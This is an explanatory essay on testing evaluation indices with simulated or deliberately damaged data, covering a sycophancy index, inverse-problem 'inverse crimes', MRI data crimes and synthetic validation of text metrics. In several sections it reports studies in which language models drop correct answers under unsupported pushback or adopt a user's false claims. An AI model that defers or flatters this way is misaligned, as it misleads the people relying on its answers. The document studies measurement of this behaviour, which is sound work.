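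### Gelman's case for simulation, and the objection to it

The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends simulating data when an analysis is confusing. A researcher may be able to fit a model just by pressing a button, but has to state how the data arise in order to simulate them. The researcher can then apply the analysis to several simulated data sets and look at the results.

For example, to write F's generator, the designer had to decide whether a model that resists the objection can still drop its answer by chance. That decision revealed that F depends on the chance rate before anyone had tested a chatbot.

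In the discussion after Gelman's recommendation, one reader objected to drawing conclusions about real data from a simulation that merely looks similar, arguing that the results can only reflect what the analyst programmed in. Another reader agreed that we learn nothing about the real world from simulation, but said it does show how a method behaves. For instance, it can show that an analysis wouldn't recover the right answer even if all its assumptions were true.

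Each side is right about a different claim. The average score of 0.38 at the highest level of deference is just 0.95 × 0.4, two numbers the designer chose, so it is not evidence of how much any chatbot flatters. The finding that 50 answers per condition are too few to put five levels in order reliably also follows from the designer's assumptions, but nobody entered it directly, and a designer could easily have missed it. "Programmed in" covers both a designer's choices and their consequences, which people are often bad at foreseeing.

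In *Simulated Data in Empirical Science*, Lehtinen and Raerinne (2023) argue that a simulation must be more realistic to show that a research tool works than to show that it doesn't. In one of their examples, Moilanen (1999) compared two methods for estimating how animal populations die out and recolonise patches of habitat. The methods were meant for many species, so Moilanen varied the size of the patches, the distances between them, and the rates of migration and extinction. Lehtinen and Raerinne warn that if simulated cases are not diverse in the relevant ways, a tool's good performance "may be just an illusion".

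One example of a failure comes from climate science. Some researchers had used a statistical method to argue that climate models disagreed with satellite measurements of temperature. Santer and colleagues simulated data with no such disagreement, and the method still found one. Their simulation had to match the real data in some respects, such as how strongly the temperature in one period depends on the temperature in the period before, but it didn't have to reproduce the whole climate. A failure would prove little if the simulated data were unlike any data the tool will be used on.

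### Simple checks that exposed published metrics

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) used simple synthetic data to test 12 published metrics for generative models, programs that produce artificial images, tables and other data. Six of the metrics measure fidelity, or how realistic the output is, and six measure diversity, or how much of the variety in the real data the output covers. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) have since built a similar pair of metrics to judge text data for training language models.

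Räisä and colleagues chose the distributions for both the "real" and the "generated" data in their checks, so they knew how a good metric should behave. They also wrote exact pass rules for a program to apply. In the simplest check, they moved one bell-shaped cloud of 1,000 points across another. A metric passed if its score peaked where the clouds coincided and was at least 0.2 higher there than at either end, with similar limits on the rest of the curve. It had to meet these conditions in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

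All 12 metrics passed this check, which is much like a directional pilot. A researcher who stopped there would have found nothing wrong with them, but all 12 failed four other checks of their basic function.

In one of these, the two clouds were six standard deviations apart in one dimension and identical in all the others. The score should have stayed the same as identical dimensions were added, up to 1,000. Räisä and colleagues suggest that most of the metrics failed because they rely on straight-line distance, in which many small differences can outweigh one large one. The arithmetic supports this explanation. For two random points, each identical dimension adds 2 to the squared distance on average, so 1,000 of them add about 2,000. The gap between the clouds adds only 36, which is less than the typical chance variation in the total, about 90.

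Another check compared continuous numbers with the same kind of numbers rounded to integers, but most failures occurred only when the rounding was very fine. The remaining two checks used overlapping cubes for which the right score was 0.2, the volume of the overlap, and varied the amount of data. No metric met the pass rule in either check.

Some scores were also impossible to interpret on their own. A fidelity metric called density is about 1 when the generated data match the real data perfectly, but in some high-dimensional checks it rose to about 200 for data that did not match. Räisä and colleagues conclude that users cannot determine from any of the metrics whether a generative model is good, rather than just better than another.

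Räisä and colleagues answer the objection that these are toy problems by arguing that a metric that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones, where several of the same difficulties may occur together. Lehtinen and Raerinne's distinction supports this argument, since the aim was to show failure. It wouldn't support the conclusion that a metric which passed every check would work on real images. Räisä and colleagues also accept that a flawed metric can be useful if its users know about the flaws.

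Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the checks. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, reran the checks with the original code, and seven of the 360 results changed. The code derived its random seeds from a Python function whose output changes between sessions, so some borderline metrics passed in one run and failed in another. Salvy and colleagues also tested two metrics of their own. One narrowly failed two checks that required at least 0.95, scoring 0.947 and 0.941. They dispute a third failure. In that check, the generated data gradually included invented types of example while the total number of examples stayed fixed. This left fewer examples of each real type, so they argue that a measure of coverage should fall, but the pass rule required that it not fall.

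Salvy and colleagues had an interest in seeing their metrics pass, but their complaint about the threshold is fair. A miss of 0.003 reflects the choice of threshold more than the quality of the metric. The main finding still holds. Both of their new metrics fail the same four checks that all 12 older ones failed.

*GICDM* (2026) later traced some errors in these metrics to hubness, the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional data to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. In one test, an image generator ran with a setting that should make its output more realistic but less varied. Salvy and colleagues' coverage metric should have fallen, but it rose from 0.64 to 0.83. After a correction for hubness, it fell from 0.79 to 0.55.

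## How can the generator decide the result in advance?

F's generator lets simulated models abandon a correct answer only by yielding, with probability s, or by chance, with probability 0.05. F subtracts the chance part, so the remainder must be yielding. The pilot is circular because F and its generator are both built on the assumption that an objection changes answers only by making the model yield. No pilot result could show that this assumption is false for real models.

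### A rival cause

Even an objection without a reason is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, so a model that was unsure of its answer might work through the question again and reach a different one. Suppose this happens with probability u. The neutral request also asks the model to check its answer, but F subtracts the changes that request causes, so u covers only the extra reconsidering caused by the objection. This reconsidering is a rival cause, meaning something other than the trait that can also change the index.

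An answer now survives the objection only if the model doesn't yield, doesn't change its mind in good faith and doesn't drop the answer by chance. If the three are independent,

P(survive) = 0.95(1 − s)(1 − u).

The share of abandoned answers is 1 minus this. Taking away the 0.05 from the neutral condition leaves

F = 0.95 − 0.95(1 − s)(1 − u) = 0.95(s + u − su).

| Simulated model | s | u | Expected F |
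|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers, sometimes reconsiders | 0 | 0.2 | 0.190 |
| Defers a fifth of the time, never reconsiders | 0.2 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Seldom defers, often reconsiders | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.352 |
| Defers more often, never reconsiders | 0.3 | 0 | 0.285 |

A model that never defers gets the same score as one that defers a fifth of the time, and the model with s = 0.1 scores higher than the one with s = 0.3. These are expected scores, so a larger sample would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

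The formula treats s and u the same way. A designer who wanted an index of open-mindedness could set s to 0, raise u from 0 to 0.4 in five steps, and get the same scores as in the original pilot, from 0 to 0.38 in perfect order. F would then pass as a measure of open-mindedness. The scores are equally likely under either name for F (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they don't favor one name over the other.

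Adding u to the generator doesn't alone solve the problem. If every simulated model has u = 0.2, F rises from 0.19 to 0.49 and still passes. If u rises together with s, the scores spread out even more and the pilot looks better than before. The fault shows up only when u varies in some other way. For example, if u falls from 0.4 to 0 while s rises from 0 to 0.4, F stays between 0.34 and 0.38 at every level.

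### Do real models reconsider?

*Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models with counterarguments and found that those expressing more uncertainty in their first answers were more likely to change them later. The paper treats this as a correlation, not as proof of a cause. The finding fits Huang and Zhang's result that a challenge moved models more where their repeated answers disagreed.

In another experiment, they replaced the model's answer in the conversation with one it gave less often. When the user then stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer more often than with no user message, by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points. The wording of the message made little difference. They conclude that a flip rate based on such answers mostly measures a return to the model's usual answer, not deference. F could have this problem too, because it keeps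 every correct answer, including lucky ones that the model would rarely repeat. The neutral request may trigger some of the same returns, which F would subtract, but it's unclear how many.

Deference and willingness to update may also be hard to separate in real models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim was correct on half of the questions. When it came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to adopt the trustworthy source's claim. Among the four leading commercial models, the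 reductions for the user and the trustworthy source had a correlation of 0.87.

These figures suggest that u and s may rise together, though they don't measure u directly, because a textbook is much better evidence than a bare objection. If u and s do rise together, F could rank real models correctly despite its fault. But a developer who trained a model to get a low F could still end up with one that ignores corrections.

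Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. So even s may not be flattery, if flattery means trying to please someone.

A defender of F could reply that a model that gives up a correct answer because of an unexplained objection has made a mistake, whatever the reason. The definitions in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) support this reply. "Unsupported yielding" is any case in which a model leaves a correct answer after pushback that contains no new information, while "rational updating" means correcting a wrong answer after relevant evidence. Good-faith reconsidering of the kind u describes would count as unsupported yielding.

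By contrast, Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. On that view, a very unsure model that changes its answer after an objection may have done nothing wrong. F is defensible as an index of instability under pushback but problematic as an index of flattery. The difference matters in practice because a model that lacks confidence in correct answers needs a different remedy from one that defers too much.

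### Other ways to build in the answer

An omitted rival cause is easy to miss because every line of the code can be correct. Designers can also build the hypothesis into the generator more directly.

Sometimes the index and the generator share a formula. Suppose a designer believes that yielding and praise are two signs of one trait. The designer picks a flattery level L, makes a simulated model yield with probability L and praise the user with probability L, and averages F and the praise rate. The expected result is 0.975L, so the composite passes. But the generator was built on the assumption that yielding and praise go together, so the pilot can't test whether they do in real models. Huang and Zhang's results give reason to doubt it, since even two kinds of pushback ranked their models in almost unrelated orders.

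Shared surface features have a similar effect. If a script makes replies flattering by inserting "you are right", and the index counts that phrase, a pass shows only that the index can find the inserted phrase. Such phrases carry some information in real replies. In *Who Flips?*, replies in which a model gave up its answer contained about six times as many capitulation phrases as replies in which it held firm. But the list of phrases included "upon reconsideration" as well as "you are right", so the count doesn't separate good-faith reconsideration from deference.

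The generator's noise can be too small or too uniform. With no randomness, an index that rose by 0.001 from one level to the next would get a perfect rank correlation. F's generator does include noise, but it uses the same chance rate after the objection and after the neutral request, and the subtraction works only if those rates are equal. If the objection confused the conversation and raised the chance rate there to 0.10, a model with no deference would score 0.05.

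Lionheart's *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* describes the same habit in electrical impedance tomography, which uses electric currents to image the inside of the body. Researchers with mathematical training tend to add independent random errors of equal size to their simulated measurements, but on a real patient, movement and varying electrode contact cause errors that affect several measurements together.

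Finally, a designer can adjust the generator until the index passes. Suppose F fails a pilot in which u varies between 0 and 0.4. The designer might decide that such high values are unrealistic and limit u to 0.08. With s in steps of 0.1, F's expected scores will then always be in the right order, because two neighbouring models can swap places only if one has a u above 0.1. The limit might be realistic, but the pass now depends on it. The change is also easy to justify afterwards, as in the invented regression method of Pawel and colleagues.

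Lionheart warns against a related practice he calls tweaking, in which researchers adjust the settings of a reconstruction program by trial and error while knowing what the image should look like. The program then does well on images similar to the ones they used, much as a neural network does well on its training data.

### The inverse crime

The inverse crime, which Trad and Sanchez describe in seismology, is the same kind of circularity. It can occur in any inverse problem, where researchers work backwards from measurements to what produced them, such as from X-ray readings to an image of the body. Colton and Kress coined the name in a textbook on wave scattering. In *The inverse crime*, Wirgin (2004) quotes and disputes their advice that the program generating the data should have "no connection to the inverse solver".

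Wirgin reduces the problem to one unknown number, x, between 0 and 1, and one measurement, d. Suppose the data follow a curve,

d = a₁x + a₂x²,

but the method assumes a straight line, d = a₁x̂, where x̂ is its estimate of x. Setting the two equal and dividing by a₁ gives

x̂ = x + (a₂/a₁)x².

If a₂/a₁ is 0.5 and the true value is 0.4, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.48, which is 20% too high. If the designer had also used the straight line to generate the test data, the estimate would have been exactly 0.4. Every other estimate would have been exact too, so the method would have looked perfect.

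The relative error is (a₂/a₁)x, so it grows with the true value. It is 5% at 0.1 and 40% at 0.8, where the estimate, 1.12, is outside the possible range. But the estimates rise whenever the true value rises, so a pass rule based on rank correlation would miss the error even if the designer generated the data from the curve.

Estimates based on F can be wrong in the same way. Dividing F by 0.95 gives a correct estimate of s only if u is 0. For a model with s = 0.2 and u = 0.1, F is 0.266 and the estimate is 0.28, which is 40% too high.

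Wirgin instead argues from the algebra that, since mismatched models cause errors, anyone who wants to recover the unknown accurately should ignore Colton and Kress's advice. This is reasonable for someone choosing a method to use on real data, where the closest possible match is best, but it doesn't work as advice on testing. The designer chooses the model behind the synthetic data but not the one behind the real data, which Wirgin accepts is unknown. If the real data follow the curve, the 20% error will occur whether or not the test revealed it.

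### Hidden sharing in MRI data

Data and method can also be matched unintentionally. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) found this in research on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner measures the strength of patterns ranging from broad shapes to small details, and a computer combines these measurements into an image. Scans are slow, so researchers develop algorithms to reconstruct an image from a fraction of the measurements.

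Raw measurements are scarce, but finished images are easy to download. Researchers therefore often convert a finished image back into artificial measurements, discard most of those measurements, reconstruct the image from the rest, and compare the result with the original.

Other software has already processed the downloaded images. Many commercial scanners add a border of zeros around the real measurements to produce a larger image. After the conversion, the real information is concentrated in the centre, where common sampling schemes also take most of their measurements. With padding to twice the original size, a common default, schemes meant to keep 17% of the data kept 24% or 38% of the real data, so the algorithm had an easier task than its developers reported.

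To measure the effect, Shimron and colleagues took raw knee scans, processed them in controlled steps, and tuned and tested three kinds of algorithm on each version. Padding to twice the size lowered the measured error by 26% to 42%. Heavy JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail, lowered it by 15% to 67%. The abstract gives the artificial improvement as up to 48%, which is lower than the 67% maximum in the paper's results.

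The compressed images looked worse, but the measured error fell because the comparison image had been compressed too. The error measure couldn't detect damage both images shared. In F's pilot, the planted level serves as the comparison image. The generator leaves out u, so close agreement between F and s shows nothing about the error u would cause.

A network trained on padded scans performed 47% worse when Shimron and colleagues applied it to unpadded ones.

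A common defence of processed data is that they are good enough for comparing algorithms, since every algorithm gets the same advantage. Shimron and colleagues accept that such comparisons are sometimes useful, but point out that researchers also compare absolute figures across papers, such as how much an algorithm speeds up a scan. A claimed tenfold speed-up might really be only twofold, which would make a careful team working with raw data look uncompetitive.

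Their results also show that the advantage can differ between methods. With one sampling scheme, compressed sensing (a classical method) and deep learning both had an error of 0.0131 on unpadded data. On padded data, the error was 0.0098 for compressed sensing and 0.0081 for deep learning, so padding turned a tie into a clear lead for deep learning. Two evaluation indices tested on the same flawed generator could be misranked in the same way.

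### What a shared model is good for

Using one model on both sides isn't always a mistake, and it can even reveal a fault in the method. Wirgin shows this by using the curve both to generate the data and to recover x. The equation then has two solutions,

x̂ = x and x̂ = −x − a₁/a₂.

If a₂/a₁ is −1 and the true value is 0.4, the other solution is 0.6. Both values produce the same measurement, so no method could distinguish them using that measurement alone. The designer learns of this ambiguity from a test that Colton and Kress would have called trivial.

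In Wirgin's more physical example, a researcher tries to find the position of a flat mirror from one reflected wave. The true position fits the data, but so do infinitely many others, spaced half a wavelength apart. A second measurement at a different frequency identifies the true position, because changing the frequency moves all the others.

The same kind of test reveals the flaw in F once the generator includes u. An F of 0.19 could come from s = 0.2 and u = 0, from s = 0 and u = 0.2, or from values of about 0.106 for both. The two abandonment rates used in F aren't enough to determine s. That would take a further condition that affects s and u differently, just as the mirror needed a second frequency. Wirgin's defence therefore works if the shared model includes the rival cause, but not if the generator and the index both leave it out. He acknowledges that his argument rests on only three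 simple examples.

Lionheart's defence is more practical. Like Trad and Sanchez, he accepts a shared model as a first check for faults in the program. He says the crime comes at the next stage, when researchers keep using simulated data without changing the model.

*Rigid Bodies as Accidental Seismoscopes* (2026) uses a formal version of this check. The paper estimates ground acceleration in an earthquake from how rigid objects moved. Before applying the method, it prescribes a motion, calculates the acceleration that would have caused it, and checks whether the method recovers that acceleration. Any discrepancy must come from the recovery procedure. A real earthquake can't provide this check, because nobody knows the true acceleration independently. The paper calls this verification in the strict sense, meaning that the method returns what it was derived to return. F's original pilot is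 good verification of this kind, and it becomes misleading only if the designer presents it as evidence that F measures flattery.

### Testing with a different solver

To go beyond verification, researchers on inverse problems often generate test data with a different solver (the program that calculates the measurements an object would produce) from the one used for reconstruction. Lionheart recommends an independent model, or at least a much finer calculation grid that isn't just a subdivision of the reconstruction grid.

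Some recent papers change only the grid. *A Unified DeepONet Framework for Logarithmically Stable Infinite-Dimensional Inverse Problems* (2026) trains a neural network on two-dimensional data from a grid with 25 points per side and tests it on data from a grid with 33. *Stochastic Reconstruction of the Speed of Sound in Breast Ultrasound Computed Tomography* (2025) goes further by generating the data with a program that simulates the sound wave over time and reconstructing the image with one that works frequency by frequency. It also reports results with the inverse crime for comparison.

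*Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (Abo Oraig, 2026) measured how much the choice of solver matters. It compared two ways of reconstructing small images of handwritten digits from a few simulated X-ray angles. The first was total variation, a classical method that favours images made of flat patches, and the second used a neural network trained to remove noise.

With no added noise and a shared solver, total variation beat the neural network by 6.4 decibels, meaning its squared error was more than four times smaller. When Abo Oraig simulated the measurements on three versions of a finer grid, the lead was 5.9, 3.3 and 1.0 decibels. At a moderate noise level, the neural network led by 3.9 to 4.0 decibels whichever solver produced the data. At that level, the error from switching to his default finer grid was only about 6% of the size of the noise, too small to matter. He retuned both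 methods for each kind of data, so some of the noise-free differences may be due to tuning.

The errors that a shared model hides thus matter most when there is little noise, so for F they matter more as the sample grows. A u of 0.02 raises the expected score of a model with no deference by 0.019. With 200 answers per condition, this is about 0.8 standard errors and would probably go unnoticed. With 20,000 answers, it is about 8 standard errors and looks like clear evidence of slight flattery.

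Changing the solver can also be a fairly mild test. In *AdjointFlow*, Hanold, Boffi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct objects from scattered waves using data from an eighth-order solver, then tested it on data from a fourth-order solver, which is usually less accurate. The error rose from 0.379% to 0.726% on one set of artificial images but hardly changed on two others, from 1.108% to 1.112% and from 1.143% to 1.242%. Adding 10% noise to the first set raised its error much more, to 2.844%.

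All these solvers still model the same physics. In the breast ultrasound study, for example, both programs assume that sound travels in two dimensions. The equivalent for F would be a second programmer rewriting the generator from the same description. This might expose a coding mistake, but if the description lists only yielding and chance, the new generator will also leave out u.

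## Do results on deliberately damaged text agree with human judgement?

Unlike F, many indices score a property of the text itself, such as the quality of a translation or the accuracy of a summary. A pilot for such an index can use deliberately damaged text, and the score should fall as the damage gets worse. Researchers who study text generation call their indices metrics. Most metrics compare a model's output with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same task.

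People have already rated thousands of real translations, summaries and answers, so researchers can check whether the metrics that do well on damaged text also agree with human judgement.

### Damaging one quality at a time

One of the 34 templates that Sai and colleagues wrote for damaging text turns "Cameron is the director of Titanic" into a false sentence by changing the name, but leaves the grammar alone. They also wrote harmless templates, such as replacing "2" with "two", which shouldn't lower the score. Fifteen annotators judged how much each kind of change would alter a text, and Sai and colleagues compared their answers with the metrics:

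deviation = (human score after − human score before) − (metric score after − metric score before).

All scores run from 0 to 1. If adding "not" to a sentence lowered the human score by 0.8 but the metric's score by only 0.05, the deviation would be −0.75, so the metric would have missed nearly all of the damage.

Scores from three metrics built on language models, BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, fell much less than human scores when a translation had a "not" added or a name or number changed. None of the dialogue metrics penalised generic replies such as "thanks", and most summary metrics were insensitive to sentences in the wrong order.

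He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, used a stricter pass rule. For translation, they scored one human translation against another, damaged the first, and scored it again. A metric failed if the damaged version didn't score lower. Where they could vary the amount of damage, the score had to fall with each increase.

Some metrics failed badly. MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. Ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end of each text cut its score from 0.961 to 0.005, but at the start they cut it only to 0.949. MAUVE's default version uses GPT-2's representation of the last token, and GPT-2, an old language model, attends mostly to nearby words. Another metric, based on how well GPT-2 can predict a text, scored random strings of common four-word phrases above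 real Wikipedia paragraphs.

When He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries, the combined BERTScore didn't fall as it should have. Its precision (how well the words in the summary match the reference) went up, which offset the drop in its recall (how much of the reference the summary covers). Every metric passed the same test on a set of single-sentence translations, probably because the two human versions were so alike that any missing words stood out.

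Damage tests and human ratings can rank metrics differently. BLEU, an old metric that counts the word sequences an output shares with the reference, passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests. But metrics built on language models match human ratings more closely. Conversely, the three metrics that missed negation in Sai and colleagues' study were among the best at matching human ratings of real outputs.

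These results are compatible because the two methods weight errors differently. If translation systems rarely drop or add a "not", a metric that ignores negation will lose little agreement with human raters. In a damage test, negation counts as much as any other error the designer thought of. He and colleagues present their tests as a complement to human ratings and acknowledge that their artificial errors don't cover real ones well.

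### Correlating the correlations

Eigler and colleagues measured the agreement directly. For question answering, the six levels at which their language model damages text are:

| Level | What the model does to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Rewords it without changing the meaning |
| 1 | Simplifies it or makes it slightly less precise |
| 2 | Leaves out a detail such as a name or date |
| 3 | Swaps one detail for a plausible but wrong one |
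| 4 | Gets the main subject or object wrong |
| 5 | Writes a fluent answer that is completely false |

The scales for translation and summarisation differ somewhat. In translation, for example, level 1 is a visible mistake in spelling or grammar.

Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 30B each damaged the text twice, once with examples of the levels in the instructions and once without, producing six synthetic versions of every dataset. Eigler and colleagues then ran seven metrics in four settings each, for a total of 28 combinations. The settings varied, for example, the length of the word sequences that BLEU counts, or the version of the neural network behind COMET, a metric trained on human ratings.

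For each setting they calculated two rank correlations:

r_hum = ρ(metric scores on real outputs, human scores)

r_syn = ρ(metric scores on damaged texts, −damage level).

The first measures agreement with people, and the second is the result of a synthetic pilot. The meta-correlation compares them across all the settings:

MC = ρ(all values of r_hum, all values of r_syn).

A value of 1 would mean that ranking the metrics by the damaged texts gives the same order as ranking them by human judgements, though the correlations themselves could differ. The table shows one setting of each metric on two tasks, using texts that Qwen 3 damaged without being given examples.

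| Metric | Czech answers: r_hum | Czech answers: r_syn | English to Czech: r_hum | English to Czech: r_syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.672 | 0.507 | 0.234 | 0.228 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.629 | 0.361 | 0.235 | 0.252 |
| BLEURT | 0.626 | 0.387 | 0.375 | 0.332 |
| METEOR | 0.616 | 0.453 | 0.226 | 0.212 |
| BERTScore | 0.609 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.238 |
| COMET | 0.537 | 0.271 | 0.392 | 0.400 |
| BLEU | 0.343 | 0.029 | 0.253 | 0.194 |

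For the Czech answers, the two rankings differ only on ROUGE-L and METEOR, by two places each. The squared differences add up to 8, so the rank correlation for the seven metrics is 1 − 48/336, or 0.86. For the translations, the correlation is 0.61.

On the Czech answers, BLEU correlates modestly with human scores (0.343), but its correlation with the planted quality was negative in four of the six synthetic versions. A designer whose pilot checked only for a positive correlation would usually have been misled into rejecting it.

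The damage scale is a likely cause, because its levels are ordered by how much the meaning changes, and the amount of rewording doesn't follow the same order. For the reference "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work", a level 0 version might be "The bridge was inaugurated in 1932, following eight years of construction", and a level 3 version might change only the year. The false level 3 sentence shares three of the reference's seven four-word sequences, while the true level 0 sentence shares none. BLEU's correlations also got worse as it counted longer sequences, which fits this explanation.

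### Good agreement in one task, poor in the next

Over all 28 settings, the meta-correlation depended heavily on the task and on the model that did the damage:

| Task | Lowest meta-correlation | Highest meta-correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech | 0.777 (Llama 3.3, no examples) | 0.956 (Qwen 3, no examples) |
| Answering questions in Ukrainian | 0.605 (Llama 3.3, no examples) | 0.821 (Qwen 3, no examples) |
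| English reading comprehension | 0.211 (Llama 4, no examples) | 0.872 (Qwen 3, no examples) |
| English news summaries | 0.043 (Llama 3.3, examples) | 0.833 (Qwen 3, examples) |
| English to Hausa | 0.032 (Qwen 3, no examples) | 0.543 (Llama 4, examples) |
| English to Czech | 0.276 (Llama 4, examples) | 0.491 (Llama 3.3, no examples) |
| English to Icelandic | 0.269 (Qwen 3, no examples) | 0.513 (Llama 3.3, no examples) |
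| Czech to Ukrainian | 0.794 (Llama 3.3, no examples) | 0.945 (Llama 4, examples) |

In their abstract, Eigler and colleagues call synthetic validation "a reliable proxy for human judgment". That is fair for the Czech and Slovak questions but too strong for summaries and most of the translations. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they say that results vary across tasks.

No generator was best on every task. Qwen 3 without examples agreed most closely with human judgement on three of the tasks and least closely on two others. Someone who had seen only its results on the Czech questions would have chosen it for Hausa, where its ranking of the metrics was almost unrelated to the human ranking.

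For summaries, relying on damaged text could lead a researcher to choose a poor index. One setting of METEOR agreed most with human judges, at 0.712, but it came eleventh on the texts that Llama 3.3 damaged when its instructions included examples. A version of BLEURT came first on those texts, though it ranks only fifteenth by agreement with people. Its correlation with the planted quality was 0.610, high enough that a researcher without human labels would have had no reason to distrust the result.

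Rewording the instructions seems to matter less. Eigler and colleagues tried five wordings, and the standard deviation of the meta-correlations across them was below 0.06 for every generator. But they tested this only on the Czech questions, where the method already worked well.

The high figures for Czech to Ukrainian are partly an artefact. The standard version of ROUGE, which also counts shared words, discards most Cyrillic letters before it compares the texts. Its four settings had almost no correlation with human scores (−0.004 to 0.020) and also came last on the damaged texts. Including these four obviously broken metrics raises the figures and makes the other metrics look easier to rank than they are.

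If we remove ROUGE from the published correlations to estimate how much this matters, the highest meta-correlation falls from 0.945 to about 0.91, and the lowest from 0.794 to about 0.67. Most of the agreement is therefore real, at least for the better generators. The method is also useful for finding faults like this one, because ROUGE's poor scores on damaged Ukrainian text would have exposed it before anyone paid for human ratings.

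### Do 28 settings count as 28 metrics?

Eigler and colleagues used several settings per metric to get enough data points for a robust correlation, but different settings of one metric can give nearly the same results. On the Czech answers, the four versions of chrF, which compares short runs of characters, have human correlations between 0.655 and 0.672. Their synthetic correlations in the Qwen 3 version are between 0.488 and 0.507, so testing all four adds little information beyond testing one.

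Other settings do differ. The four versions of BLEURT range from 0.358 to 0.626 on the same human scores, and a version of COMET that does not use the reference gets 0.102, while the other three COMET versions get more than 0.5. The effective number of data points is probably between seven and 28.

With 28 independent points, a rank correlation must reach about 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level. With seven, it must reach about 0.79. The best result for English to Czech, 0.491, passes only the first threshold, while the results above 0.9 pass both.

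A low meta-correlation can also understate how useful a pilot is. For English to Czech, 22 of the 28 settings have human correlations between 0.20 and 0.26, so their exact order may be mostly chance, and no pilot could be expected to reproduce it. The setting that agreed best with people, a version of COMET, still came first or second on the damaged texts from every generator. A researcher who only wanted to pick a good metric would have done well, despite meta-correlations below 0.5.

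Eigler and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that ranking is difficult for English to Czech because it is a long-standing competition task and the systems are consistently good. They say outputs in languages such as Hausa and Icelandic vary more, but the meta-correlations for those languages are hardly better. Near-ties between metrics may explain the Hausa result as well, since 24 of its 28 correlations with human judgement lie between 0.15 and 0.20.

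### Planted and natural errors differ in kind

Testing a metric well requires realistic errors, but real ones are hard to collect. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a test for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), gives the usual reasons. Natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, differ between models, and are expensive to label. Real errors also become scarcer as models improve. *OptArgus* (2026), which studies errors in mathematical models that AI writes for planning problems, left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of its natural test set because they would have made too few mistakes to study.

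Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared planted errors with the mistakes of real summarisers. One method swapped names, numbers or pronouns and inserted "not". Another used low-ranked paraphrases from a language model, which are more likely to contain mistakes.

Real errors differed from the artificial ones, and they also varied between two collections of news. On XSum, which has one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, 60% of one model's errors added information that wasn't in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 14% of the summaries contained errors, and most of those came from merging sentences. One summary said that two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The name-swapping method produced hardly any errors about events except by changing pronouns.

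Goyal and Durrett then trained detectors on the planted errors. The detectors' accuracy was above 90% on new planted errors, but only 64% to 77% on real CNN/Daily Mail errors and 51% to 54% on real XSum errors, where guessing would give 50%. A synthetic pilot would not have revealed this drop, because it would have tested the detectors only on planted errors.

Training on real errors fixed the problem only for the collection they came from. A detector trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries scored 78.7% on XSum, but the best such detector scored 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail. Part of the gap therefore comes from moving between kinds of text, and it would remain even if the planted errors exactly matched real errors from another collection.

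*Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites a similar argument about translation by Guerreiro and colleagues. An early method of planting errors produced sentences that were fluent but wrong, while real hallucinations include translations that get stuck repeating a phrase and ones that have nothing to do with the source. *OptArgus* notes that one output with natural errors may contain several mistakes that affect each other, which a template that plants one clean error can't reproduce.

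Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe a compromise called semi-natural data. The researcher makes errors likely, for example by withholding the document a model needs to answer a question, and then collects the errors the model makes. These errors are genuine, but they are skewed towards the kind that the missing document causes. The researcher also gives up some control, because nobody sets the severity of the errors in advance.

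### Frequency and visibility

Planted errors are usually far more common in a test set than natural errors are in real use, which can make a detector look more useful than it is. *HalluPeer* (2026), for example, trained detectors only on planted errors to find false claims in scientific peer reviews, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 genuine hallucinations. The best detector caught all 20.

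The detector trained on planted errors caught all 20 real hallucinations. This is good evidence that such training can transfer, although with only 20 cases the 95% Wilson interval for the true detection rate runs from 84% to 100%. The detector also raised a false alarm on 22.1% of the cases without a hallucination. If each case is a whole review, that makes about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of the flagged reviews would contain a real error. On a synthetic test set split evenly between sound and faulty reviews, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make 82% of the flags correct.

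Planted errors can also be easier to see than real ones. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark the wrong words in long image captions. Human annotators corrected captions by Gemini 3 Pro, which gave a set of real errors and a set of clean captions to damage. To avoid obvious errors, they had one model alter details in a clean caption and a second model try to spot the changes without seeing the image. They removed every error the second model caught, then repeated the process.

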